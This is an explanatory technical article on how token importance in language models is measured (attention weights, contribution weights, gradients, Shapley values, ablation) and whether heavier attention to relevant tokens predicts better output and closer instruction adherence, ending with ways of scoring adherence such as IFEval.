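# Token importance and the quality, relevance and instruction adherence of language model output

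## What does it mean to say that a model attends to the relevant part of its input?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Nearly all current ones are transformers, the design set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Attention, the central calculation in a transformer, gives every earlier piece of the text a number between 0 and 1 each time the model processes a new piece. These numbers look like a record of what the model took into account, so researchers have asked whether answers with heavier attention to the words that matter for a task are more accurate, are more relevant or follow instructions more closely.

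The running example in this section is the prompt "Summarise the report in exactly three bullet points", followed by a report of a few pages. A reader can easily see that the answer's format depends on the words "exactly three bullet points", and can work out, with more effort, which sentences of the report a fair summary needs. If the model returns five bullets, one possible explanation is that it attended too little to "exactly three". We need to know what the model computes to say what that explanation means and whether it is true.

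### From text to the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software that splits text into tokens usually merges a space into the word after it, so the same word can be split differently depending on whether a space comes before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues give an example in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021): " Ralph" with its space is often one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Anyone who wants to measure attention to an instruction must first decide which tokens belong to it.

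Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector. At any depth, then, the vector is a running total of the token's starting values and everything the layers have contributed so far, and Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, write the update as

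new vector = old vector + attention contribution + MLP contribution

where the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention carries information between positions. If the word "three" is to affect a bullet that the model writes two hundred tokens later, some attention calculation somewhere has to move the information.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A summary of 150 tokens takes 150 steps, and each step computes its own attention weights.

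Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel. Llama-2 7B, one of the models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,024 heads in all. For the current token, a head computes a vector called a query. For that token and every earlier one it also computes a key and a value. The match between query and key decides how much the head reads from a token, and the value holds what it reads there:

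Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are matrices of the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ / √dₖ is a table of raw attention scores, which many papers call logits. Dividing by √dₖ keeps long vectors from producing scores so large that training stalls.

### Softmax, attention mass and the effect of a bias

Softmax turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights that add up to 1:

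weight of token j = e^sⱼ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

Suppose the model is about to write its first bullet and one head can attend to only three tokens: "three" with a score of 2, "bullet" with 1 and "report" with 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

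Each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the weight on "three" from 0.665 to 0.399, although the score for "three" doesn't change. A low weight can therefore mean that a token is a poor match, or that it is a good match but other tokens are too.

The attention mass of any set of tokens is the sum of their attention weights. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the tokens of an instruction, and *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) uses it for the image tokens that belong to one road user. Whether a given mass is high depends on how much of the input the set makes up. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 10-token instruction and a 990-token report gives the instruction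 a mass of 0.01, so a mass of 0.10 is ten times the even share. If the report were a tenth as long, 0.10 would be close to the even share.

Each attention mass belongs to one head, in one layer, at one position. "The model's attention to the instruction" summarises thousands of such numbers, and researchers summarise them differently, so two studies of "attention" may not have measured the same quantity. Guardieiro and colleagues compare methods by plotting weights averaged over heads at the last input token. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the largest value among the relevant tokens instead of the sum, and for much of their analysis they use the size of the vector that the head moves instead of the weight.

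Some experiments deliberately change attention, usually by adding a constant b, called a bias, to the scores of a chosen set of tokens before the softmax. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of the chosen tokens' scores, and R the sum for all the other tokens. The mass of the set is S / (S + R), and its odds, the mass divided by the mass of the other tokens, are S / R. Adding b to a score multiplies its exponential by e^b, so S becomes e^b × S, R does not change, and the odds are multiplied by e^b.

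If b = ln 4, or about 1.39, the bias multiplies the instruction's odds by 4. An instruction with a mass of 0.10 goes from odds of 1/9 to 4/9, so its new mass is 4/13, or about 0.31, rather than 0.40. The same bias raises a mass of 0.50 to 0.80, but a mass of 0.001 only to 0.004. This is why, as Guardieiro and colleagues point out, a small constant bias changes little in heads where the instruction received almost no attention to begin with.

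In the example, the instruction gains weight because every other token loses 23% of its own, and those tokens are mostly the report that the model is supposed to summarise. This arithmetic is exact only for a single head, because the altered output goes into the residual stream and changes the vectors from which heads in later layers compute their scores. *MORE* (2026), a paper on image generation, contains the odds formula for a bias that starts at 2 (a factor of 7.4) and fades as the image takes shape. There too, the formula covers only the attention in each layer, and the effect on the finished image has to be measured.

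### Attention sinks

The token that receives the most attention in a language model is usually the first one, whatever it happens to be. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how the last token's attention was distributed, averaged over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens. In every layer except the bottom two, the first token often received more than half of that attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in widely used models.

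An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little. The first token can be a sink, and so can punctuation and other delimiters. The common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put all its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. This is the case in most texts for a head that specialises in closing brackets, for example. Such a head can attend to the first token with almost no effect on its output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports measurements showing that the first token's value vector is unusually small, while its key points in a direction that matches the queries well. Sinks may even be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) presents evidence that they slow down the mixing of information between tokens and so make a model less sensitive to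 small disturbances in the prompt.

Sinks complicate the measurement of attention. Suppose one head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, which is the sink, 0.10 to the instruction and 0.30 to the report, while another gives 0.84, 0.04 and 0.12. The instruction gets two and a half times as much attention in the first head, but if the sink is excluded, it gets a quarter of the remaining attention in both. A researcher has to choose whether to count the sink, and that choice can change which of two answers is judged to have attended more to the instruction.

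Not all models follow the textbook formula. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, each head has an extra learned score that belongs to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the weight this score receives without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), gpt-oss 20B still dumps weight on the first token, particularly in the middle layers, even though the extra score should make this unnecessary. The claim that the sink contributes little may also be too strong for some systems. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, cites recent work in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

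### Relevance, attention and importance

The literature uses these words loosely. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (2024), for instance, describes raw attention scores as "relevance scores" and says the weights quantify the "degree of influence" of each token. If these descriptions were true by definition, there would be no need to test whether attention reflects a token's relevance or influence.

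Relevance is judged from outside the model that writes the summary. A person, a rule or another model can mark "exactly three" as relevant without running that model. Attention describes which positions a head inside the model takes information from. Importance is a token's causal effect, or how much the output changes when the token changes. Ablation tests this directly by removing or masking the token and comparing the results, while attribution methods try to estimate the same effect with a score for each token.

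A token's attention weight can differ from its importance because the head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it moves. A weight of 0.60 on a value vector of length 0.1 moves 0.06 units, while a weight of 0.10 on one of length 5 moves 0.5, about eight times as much.

In the running example it is not hard to construct each property on its own. Say the model produces five bullets, produces the same five after someone deletes "exactly three", and has no head that gives those words more than a trace of weight. The words are relevant and nothing else. Now take a full stop in the middle of the report on which many heads park their attention. Replace it with a semicolon and the summary stays the same, so there is attention but neither relevance nor importance. (The very first token is a less tidy case. Its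 identity hardly matters, but removing it altogether damages the output badly, because a large part of the softmax's denominator vanishes with it.)

A token can be important even if no head attends to it while the model writes its answer. Suppose the report contains a stray footer in German that is irrelevant to any summary but causes the model to answer in German. Tokens after the footer may have attended to it earlier and stored some of its information in their own vectors, and the heads then attend to those tokens as the model writes its bullets. Influence between positions always requires attention at some point, but not necessarily from the position where the answer appears.

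Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, calls this indirect route relay. To measure it, Xiang ran a model on two different prompts followed by identical text, then split the difference between the runs into what later tokens read from the prompt itself and what they read from the tokens in between. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, relay made up 73% to 97% of the late difference from the second layer up before training and roughly half after it. The trained figure is less reliable because the two routes partly cancel each other after training, so their shares no longer add up neatly. Xiang still concludes that attention weights are an unreliable guide to how much of a prompt survives, because of relay and because sinks dominate the weights of a trained model.

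Importance also depends on which feature of the output is being considered. Deleting "three" may change the number of bullets without changing their content, while deleting a paragraph of the report may change the content but not the number of bullets.

### The hypothesis

Separating the terms makes the question empirical. A researcher can mark the relevant tokens in advance, choose the heads, layers and positions to measure, and compute the attention mass on the marked tokens. The researcher can also score the output by a stated standard, without looking at the attention. The hypothesis is that outputs tend to score higher when more attention mass falls on the relevant tokens.

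The hypothesis can be tested across prompts or across repeated answers. The first test compares many instructions and reports, and checks whether the summaries with the right number of bullets are the ones where "exactly three" (or "exactly five") drew more attention. The second gives the model the same prompt a hundred times, lets chance vary the wording of the answers, and compares those that follow the instruction with those that don't. The second test is stricter because the difficulty of the prompt and the length of the report stay constant. But every run on the same prompt performs the same calculation until the model picks its first token, so attention at the end of the prompt is identical for good and bad answers, and only attention during writing can distinguish them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues look at the position just before the answer begins, so they could test the hypothesis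 across prompts but not across repetitions.

The relation between attention and output quality need not be positive. Yuksekgonul and colleagues remark that either result was conceivable beforehand, including that more attention would accompany more fabrication. For example, a head might attend repeatedly to the word "three" because the model has failed to track how many bullets it has written. There may also be no relation, if the information arrives indirectly through other tokens or if the heads that matter are too few to show up in an average.

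If the hypothesis holds, its most modest use is to detect errors. This requires only a correlation that carries over to new prompts, whatever causes it. Detection can also happen early. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict factual errors halfway through the layers, before the model had produced an answer. But the method requires access to the weights inside the model, so in practice most researchers can use it only on open-weight models.

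Saying that the model wrote five bullets *because* it neglected "exactly three" means that the missing attention helped cause the error. The two might instead share a cause, such as a report so long that it both dilutes the attention and makes the task harder.

Attention steering tries to correct errors by changing the attention weights while the model runs. It works only if putting more weight on the instruction improves the answer, and that extra weight is taken from the report. Guardieiro and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a moderate bias toward an instruction makes it harder to override, while too large a bias suppresses details that the answer needs. The model could then produce three correctly formatted bullet points that contain very little of the report.

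## How is the importance of an input token measured, and do the measures agree?

To test whether answers improve when a model relies more on the relevant tokens, a researcher first needs to measure that reliance. Attention weights are the measure that takes the least computation to obtain. Researchers also use several others, and the measures can rank the tokens of the same prompt quite differently, partly because of error and partly because they measure different things.

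### Attention weights and contribution weights

Attention weights are easy to collect because the model already computes them as it runs. But a model with 1,024 heads produces about 500 million weights for a 1,000-token prompt, and a researcher has to condense them into one score per token. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) scores a token in each head by the mean weight it receives from its own position and all later ones.

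An average of raw weights still leaves out the length of the value vectors. Say one head gives a weight of 0.6 to an attention sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to the instruction token "three", whose value vector has length 2. The sink contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the head's output, and "three" contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. "Three" therefore contributes almost seven times as much as the sink, although the sink has three times the attention weight.

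Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define the contribution weight of token j at position i as

cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, αᵢⱼvⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector after the head's final linear map, and oᵢ is the output, the sum of the weighted value vectors. The angle brackets stand for the dot product. Contribution weights add up to 1, as attention weights do, but a token's contribution weight is negative if its value vector has a negative dot product with the output.

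To finish the example, suppose the report receives the remaining attention of 0.2 and has a value vector of length 1 at right angles to that of "three", and the sink's value vector points in the opposite direction to that of "three". The output is then 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34 in the direction of "three" and 0.2 in the direction of the report. The contribution weights are 0.87 for "three", 0.26 for the report and −0.13 for the sink, even though the sink received the most attention.

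Real models also show a gap between attention and contribution. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.142. (The paper gives identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) The gap is smaller in the 1B model, at 0.632 against 0.243. For all the other tokens, attention weight is a fair guide to contribution, but it explained only 45% of the variance in contribution weights, while attention weight times direction explained 83%.

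The sink's negative value in the example is also realistic. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from those of the other tokens. When they shrank this vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse, so a token with a small contribution can still affect the predictions.

Like raw attention, contribution weights cover only one layer. They describe what enters the residual stream there, and later layers may amplify that information or leave it unused.

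### Gradients, deletions and Shapley values

The remaining measures start from the output. Let f be a score for it, such as the log-probability that the model assigns to the summary it wrote. The gradient of f with respect to a token is the rate at which f changes when someone nudges the vector that represents the token at the input. A common version multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

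Aⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

Leave-one-out ablation removes the token altogether and compares the scores:

Aⱼ = f(x) − f(x without token j)

When a prompt repeats an instruction, both measures can miss its influence. Suppose the words "in exactly three bullet points" appear at the start and end of the prompt, and either copy is enough to make the model comply. The output scores 1 if it has three bullets and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting either copy alone leaves the output's score at 1, so each copy's importance is 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting both lowers the output's score to 0, but anyone who read only the two importance values would conclude that the instruction had no influence.

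The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed for sharing credit in such cases. It averages the effect of adding a token over every order in which the tokens could arrive:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other tokens, and n is the number of tokens. Two copies of the instruction can be added in two orders. In each order, the first copy raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each copy's average is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the instruction's full effect.

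An exact Shapley value requires a score for every subset of the tokens, which means more than a million runs for 20 tokens. Practical methods approximate the value or treat a whole sentence as one unit. LIME, a related method, deletes random subsets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the results.

Integrated gradients offer another way around the problem of repetition. They add up gradients along a straight path from an empty input x′, often all zeros, to the real one:

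Aⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A toy version of the repeated instruction shows the difference. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, be the strengths of the two copies, and let f = a + b − ab. With both copies at full strength, the gradient for the first is 1 − b = 0, so the plain gradient wrongly gives it no importance, as leave-one-out does. If both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, with a = b = t, the gradient along that path is 1 − t, which averages 0.5. This equals the Shapley value because the function is so simple. In a real network the two generally differ.

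The scores from integrated gradients should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice they may not, because a computer can only sum over a limited number of steps and some networks are not smooth along the path. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The median discrepancy was 56% of f(x) − f(x′) with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path, and gradients don't capture those changes. Holding that choice fixed reduced the discrepancy with 200 steps to 17%.

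### Replacing tokens instead of deleting them

Deleting "three" from "Summarise the report in exactly three bullet points" leaves an ungrammatical sentence. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing number or the broken grammar. Some methods avoid this problem by replacing the token with other tokens instead of deleting it.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the response r given the full prompt p with its probability when the token at position j is unknown:

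Aⱼ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token j unknown) ]

Shilpika and colleagues compute the lower probability because the model does not output it directly. They insert every token of the vocabulary into the gap in turn, record the probability of the original response after each, and average these probabilities, weighting each by how well its token fits the surrounding prompt. If only "three", "five" and "ten" could fill the gap, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the response had probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 after them, the average would be 0.158. The score for "three" would then be the natural logarithm of 0.30 / 0.158, or 0.64.

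A token's score is negative if the response would have been more likely with another token in its place. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score in one prompt for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had produced a rambling answer. The model favoured "Sentence" at that point, and the answer became more coherent when Shilpika and colleagues made the change. A repeated instruction would still be a problem, because the second copy makes "three" almost the only plausible token in the first. The average then hardly differs from the original probability, and the score is close to 0.

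Most of the methods so far need probabilities or internal values, which many commercial models don't expose. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use only the model's written answers. They swap a token for one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, collect many answers to both the original and altered prompts, and convert each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model. The token's score is the energy distance between the two groups of answers: twice the average distance between answers from different groups, minus the average distance within each group. Collecting many answers helps separate the effect of the swap from the variation that random sampling produces even when the prompt is unchanged, and it allows a significance test.

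Replacing a token with a similar one can give the opposite result to deleting it. Replacing "three" with its close neighbour "four" should change the number of bullets. Replacing "bullet" with "bulleted" should change nothing, although the model might well write a paragraph if "bullet" were deleted.

The costs differ by several orders of magnitude:

| Measure | Computation for a prompt of n tokens | Access to the model |
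|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The ordinary run | Internal values |
| Contribution weights | The ordinary run plus some arithmetic on value vectors | Internal values |
| Gradient | One extra backward pass | Internal values |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and a backward pass per step, often for 20 to 200 steps or more | Internal values |
| Leave-one-out | n extra runs | Output probabilities or answers |
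| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs | Output probabilities or answers |
| Probabilistic attribution | n runs for each token in the vocabulary | Output probabilities |
| Black-box sensitivity test | n × neighbours × samples, each a full answer | Answers only, plus an embedding model |

Probabilistic attribution on a 50-token prompt takes about 2.5 million evaluations for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that restricting the sum to the most likely replacements would reduce the computation.

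### Testing a ranking by removing tokens

Nobody has a list of true importance scores for a real prompt, so researchers judge a measure by what happens when they act on it. The two most common faithfulness tests are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top k tokens alone)

A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the score a lot. It has low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens nearly preserves the score. These tests can also miss important tokens. With the repeated instruction, removing one copy doesn't lower the score, whichever measure chose it, and the effect appears only when both copies are among the top k tokens.

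Cunningham and Muça Cirone applied both tests to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). They ranked the tokens by four measures: attention weight, that weight times the length of the token's value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. Then they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. In a second series they did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens.

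Contribution weights performed best for every model at every removal rate, and raw attention performed worst of the four measures. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output's length added a little, and accounting for direction helped most. On several question-answering benchmarks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when the tokens to keep were chosen by contribution weight.

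This is good evidence that raw attention leaves out something important, but the comparison favours contribution weights in some respects. The test zeroes value vectors inside the model instead of deleting words from the prompt, and contribution weights are built from those vectors. All the competitors are variants of attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether contribution weights beat gradients or leave-one-out. On GSM8K, the models had to predict the text of the problems rather than solve them.

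The treatment of sinks also affects the result. In the main experiment, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected sink tokens from removal. When they lifted the protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Under the definition of comprehensiveness, this is a success for attention, because the tokens it ranked highest were indispensable. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count it as a failure because sinks carry no meaning. Their reading makes sense if the goal is to learn which content the model used, but it depends on a choice about what importance means, which the test result cannot settle.

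Other comparisons are smaller. Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five alternatives, including LIME and two gradient methods, on six models and seven prompts. Their score did better than the alternatives or about as well in most cases. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and seven prompts are too few to rank the methods.

A measure can also fail one standard and pass another. Nguyen's integrated gradients had large discrepancies, but removing tokens in the order given by the gradients lowered the output score faster than removing them in a random order for 91% of the output tokens. Restoring tokens in that order did better than a random order for 78%. The size of the discrepancy correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

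### One method, several rankings

The same method can rank input tokens differently depending on which output score it is applied to. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the logits (the raw scores before the softmax over the vocabulary), probabilities and log-probabilities of the same output tokens, using answers to 120 factual questions. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The five highest-ranked prompt tokens for log-probability and probability overlapped by 43%.

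Integrated gradients for probability and log-probability show low agreement, even though one quantity always rises with the other, because the method adds up gradients along a path. The gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. At any single point, this multiplies the gradients of all input tokens by the same number, so a plain gradient would rank the tokens identically for both. But p changes along the path, so the probability version depends mostly on the stretches where the model already gives the answer a high probability, while the log-probability version has no such weighting.

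These figures come from one attribution method applied to one model. The method was numerically unreliable on that model, so calculation error may explain some of the reordering. Still, a paper that reports "the attribution" of a prompt token without naming the attributed quantity omits a choice that can change its results.

Importance scores also depend on which tokens can receive one. In Nguyen's experiment, the tokens that the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, more than the user's question, which received 25%. The system prompt received 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template received the rest. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one.

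When the model writes the third bullet in the summary example, the two bullets above it are already strong evidence of what comes next, so "three" may get a low score. It would be a mistake to conclude that the instruction had no effect, because it may have shaped the first two bullets. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

Rankings from one model may not carry over to another either. Rauba and colleagues compared word rankings across seven models and found Spearman correlations between −0.07 and 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they describe as relatively well aligned, was only 0.14. Some of this disagreement may be noise. In their clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and when most words have little effect, much of their order is due to chance.

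### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about these disagreements is in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). At the time, many text classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, and papers often printed the attention weights as a heatmap to explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

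They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 when every pair is in the same order and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree. The mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out scores was similar or a little lower on these two datasets. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

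For the second point, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found another set of weights that emphasised different words, including "was", and left the prediction at 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be the reason for the prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

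Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention shows which inputs matter to the attention layer itself. They set chosen attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted label changed. Removing the item with the most attention usually had more effect than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label.

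Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the label flipped. In 10 of the 16 models whose items carried information about their context, removing items in gradient order flipped the label in fewer steps than removing them in attention order for more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which is milder than Jain and Wallace's conclusion.

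Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique, arguing that attention can still be one explanation among several when two sets of weights lead to the same prediction.

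Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. If this does not hurt performance on a task, attention can explain little about that task. The second trains the model repeatedly from different random starts to see how much the weights normally vary. The third gives the learned weights to a simpler network to see whether they improve its performance. The fourth trains a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention weights.

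The two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as an explanation. Attention could predict good answers without being a unique explanation. Its low agreement with gradients and leave-one-out is more relevant to whether it does, and Jain and Wallace's data suggest a cause. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately, the mean τ between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the film reviews and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on the newsgroup posts. A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each position before the attention layer reads it, so attention to a position is partly attention to the neighbouring words.

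Transformers mix information in every layer, which is the relay effect Xiang measured, so the same problem should affect them. The 2019 figures don't apply to current language models, because those classifiers had one or two attention layers and current models have dozens, each with many heads.

Later work has tried to correct attention weights rather than accept or reject them. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong. They isolate "efficient attention", the components of the attention matrix that matter for explanation, and report that it has a causal role in the output on tasks that depend on context. Raw weights contain something superfluous because a head can shift weight between two tokens with identical value vectors without changing its output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's token-removal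 results are consistent with this, since the ranking by raw weights improved once they took the value vectors into account.

Bastings and Filippova asked why it matters whether attention is faithful when other importance measures already exist, and *Order in the Court* (2021) repeats the question. One reason is that other measures can require thousands of extra runs, too many for a monitor that checks every answer. Another is that attention steering changes attention weights directly, so predicting its effects requires knowing how those weights relate to the output.

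### What the disagreement means for a correlation with quality

Most correlations between measures in this literature compare tokens within one prompt, whereas a study of output quality compares whole prompts or answers. Two measures that rank the words of a prompt differently might still agree about which prompts' instructions have the most influence, so researchers have to check agreement across prompts separately.

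Even if two measures of token importance agree moderately, one can be linked to instruction adherence when the other is not. Suppose that, across many prompts, attention mass on the instruction has a correlation of 0.3 with adherence, and a gradient score for the instruction has a correlation of 0.6 with attention mass. The gradient score's correlation with adherence could then be anywhere between −0.58 and 0.94. In this example, it is guaranteed to be positive only if the two measures have a correlation above 0.95 with each other. A study that links attention to good answers therefore shows this only for attention as it was measured there, and researchers have to repeat the test with gradients or ablation before the result can count as evidence about a token's influence.

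## How can relevance, quality and instruction adherence be scored?

A study that links attention to good answers needs a measure of attention, a list of the input tokens that count as relevant, and a score for each output. Mistakes in the list or the scores can hide a real link or produce a false one.

### Marking the relevant tokens

The surest way to know which tokens state a constraint is to add the constraint to the prompt yourself. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) added constraints to maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks, so they knew where each constraint began and ended. They derived the constraints from the model's own earlier answers. If a model had solved a problem in 18 sentences, the added constraint might require at least 18. Scripts extracted the constraints on length and keywords,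 and another language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote those on method, style and structure. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the answers they came from.

Planted constraints have accurate labels, but the prompts are artificial. One maths prompt forbids the word "metal", which few people would do. The constraints are also grouped after the task by default, so attention to them is hard to separate from attention to the end of the prompt.

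Human annotators can mark constraints in natural prompts, including constraints spread over several sentences. Marking them by hand is slow, and people disagree about where a constraint begins and ends. One annotator might mark only "three", and another "exactly three bullet points". If each word is one token with an attention weight of 0.01, the constraint's attention mass is 0.01 under the first label and 0.04 under the second.

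A language model can do the marking much faster. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to extract the text stating each constraint, then located that text among the prompt's tokens. An extractor can miss a constraint, include part of the task, or paraphrase the text so that it no longer matches the prompt. If these errors are random, they mostly weaken a correlation. They matter more if the extractor tends to miss the same buried constraints as the model under study, because the study then leaves out many of that model's failures.

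All these methods mark the words that state an instruction, but a model may store the instruction at another token. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked at the last token of each instruction, which in their prompts was always a full stop or a colon. They copied its vectors into a run of the same model that had a filler token in place of the instruction. The correct answer then moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the punctuation mark carried information about the task. A head could therefore pick up an instruction by attending to its full stop, which would count as inattention if only the words were labelled. Labelling the full stop too would not fully solve this, because punctuation can also be an attention sink.

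Raters should finish marking the relevant tokens before they see the output. Suppose a fair summary of the report needs sentences 2, 5 and 9, but the model summarises sentences 2, 5 and 7. A rater who has read the summary could easily mark sentence 7 as relevant because the third bullet comes from it. The model probably attended to that sentence while writing the bullet, so the study would record a poor summary with high attention to the relevant tokens. Labels made this way follow the model's attention whether the answer is good or bad. Choosing the relevant tokens by their ablation scores on the same output causes a similar problem. Qi and colleagues avoid it by taking their constraints from an earlier answer rather than the one they score.

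### Constraints that a program can check

The most widely used test of instruction adherence is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints that a short program can check. The 25 types of constraint include word limits, forbidden words, a ban on commas and an exact number of bullet points, such as three.

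Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so a trivial difference can make the response fail. For example, if a prompt requires a particular closing sentence and the model puts it in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the response, which are the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The response passes if any version passes.

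Removing lines gets rid of introductions such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also turn a failure into a pass. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a response that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed. Similarly, if a model returns only five one-line bullets, removing the first and last lines leaves three, and loose scoring counts the response as following "exactly three bullet points". Strict scoring is safer for constraints that involve counting. Across the whole benchmark, loose scoring raised the share of constraints satisfied only from 83.6% to 85.4% for GPT-4 and from 55.8% to 59.1% for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model.

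Zhou and colleagues also report the share of prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint, which was 76.9% for GPT-4 under strict scoring. A response that meets two of three constraints scores 0 on this measure and 2/3 when each constraint counts separately. Separate scores suit attention studies better, because each constraint has its own tokens. A researcher can then check whether the model used commas when it attended little to "no commas".

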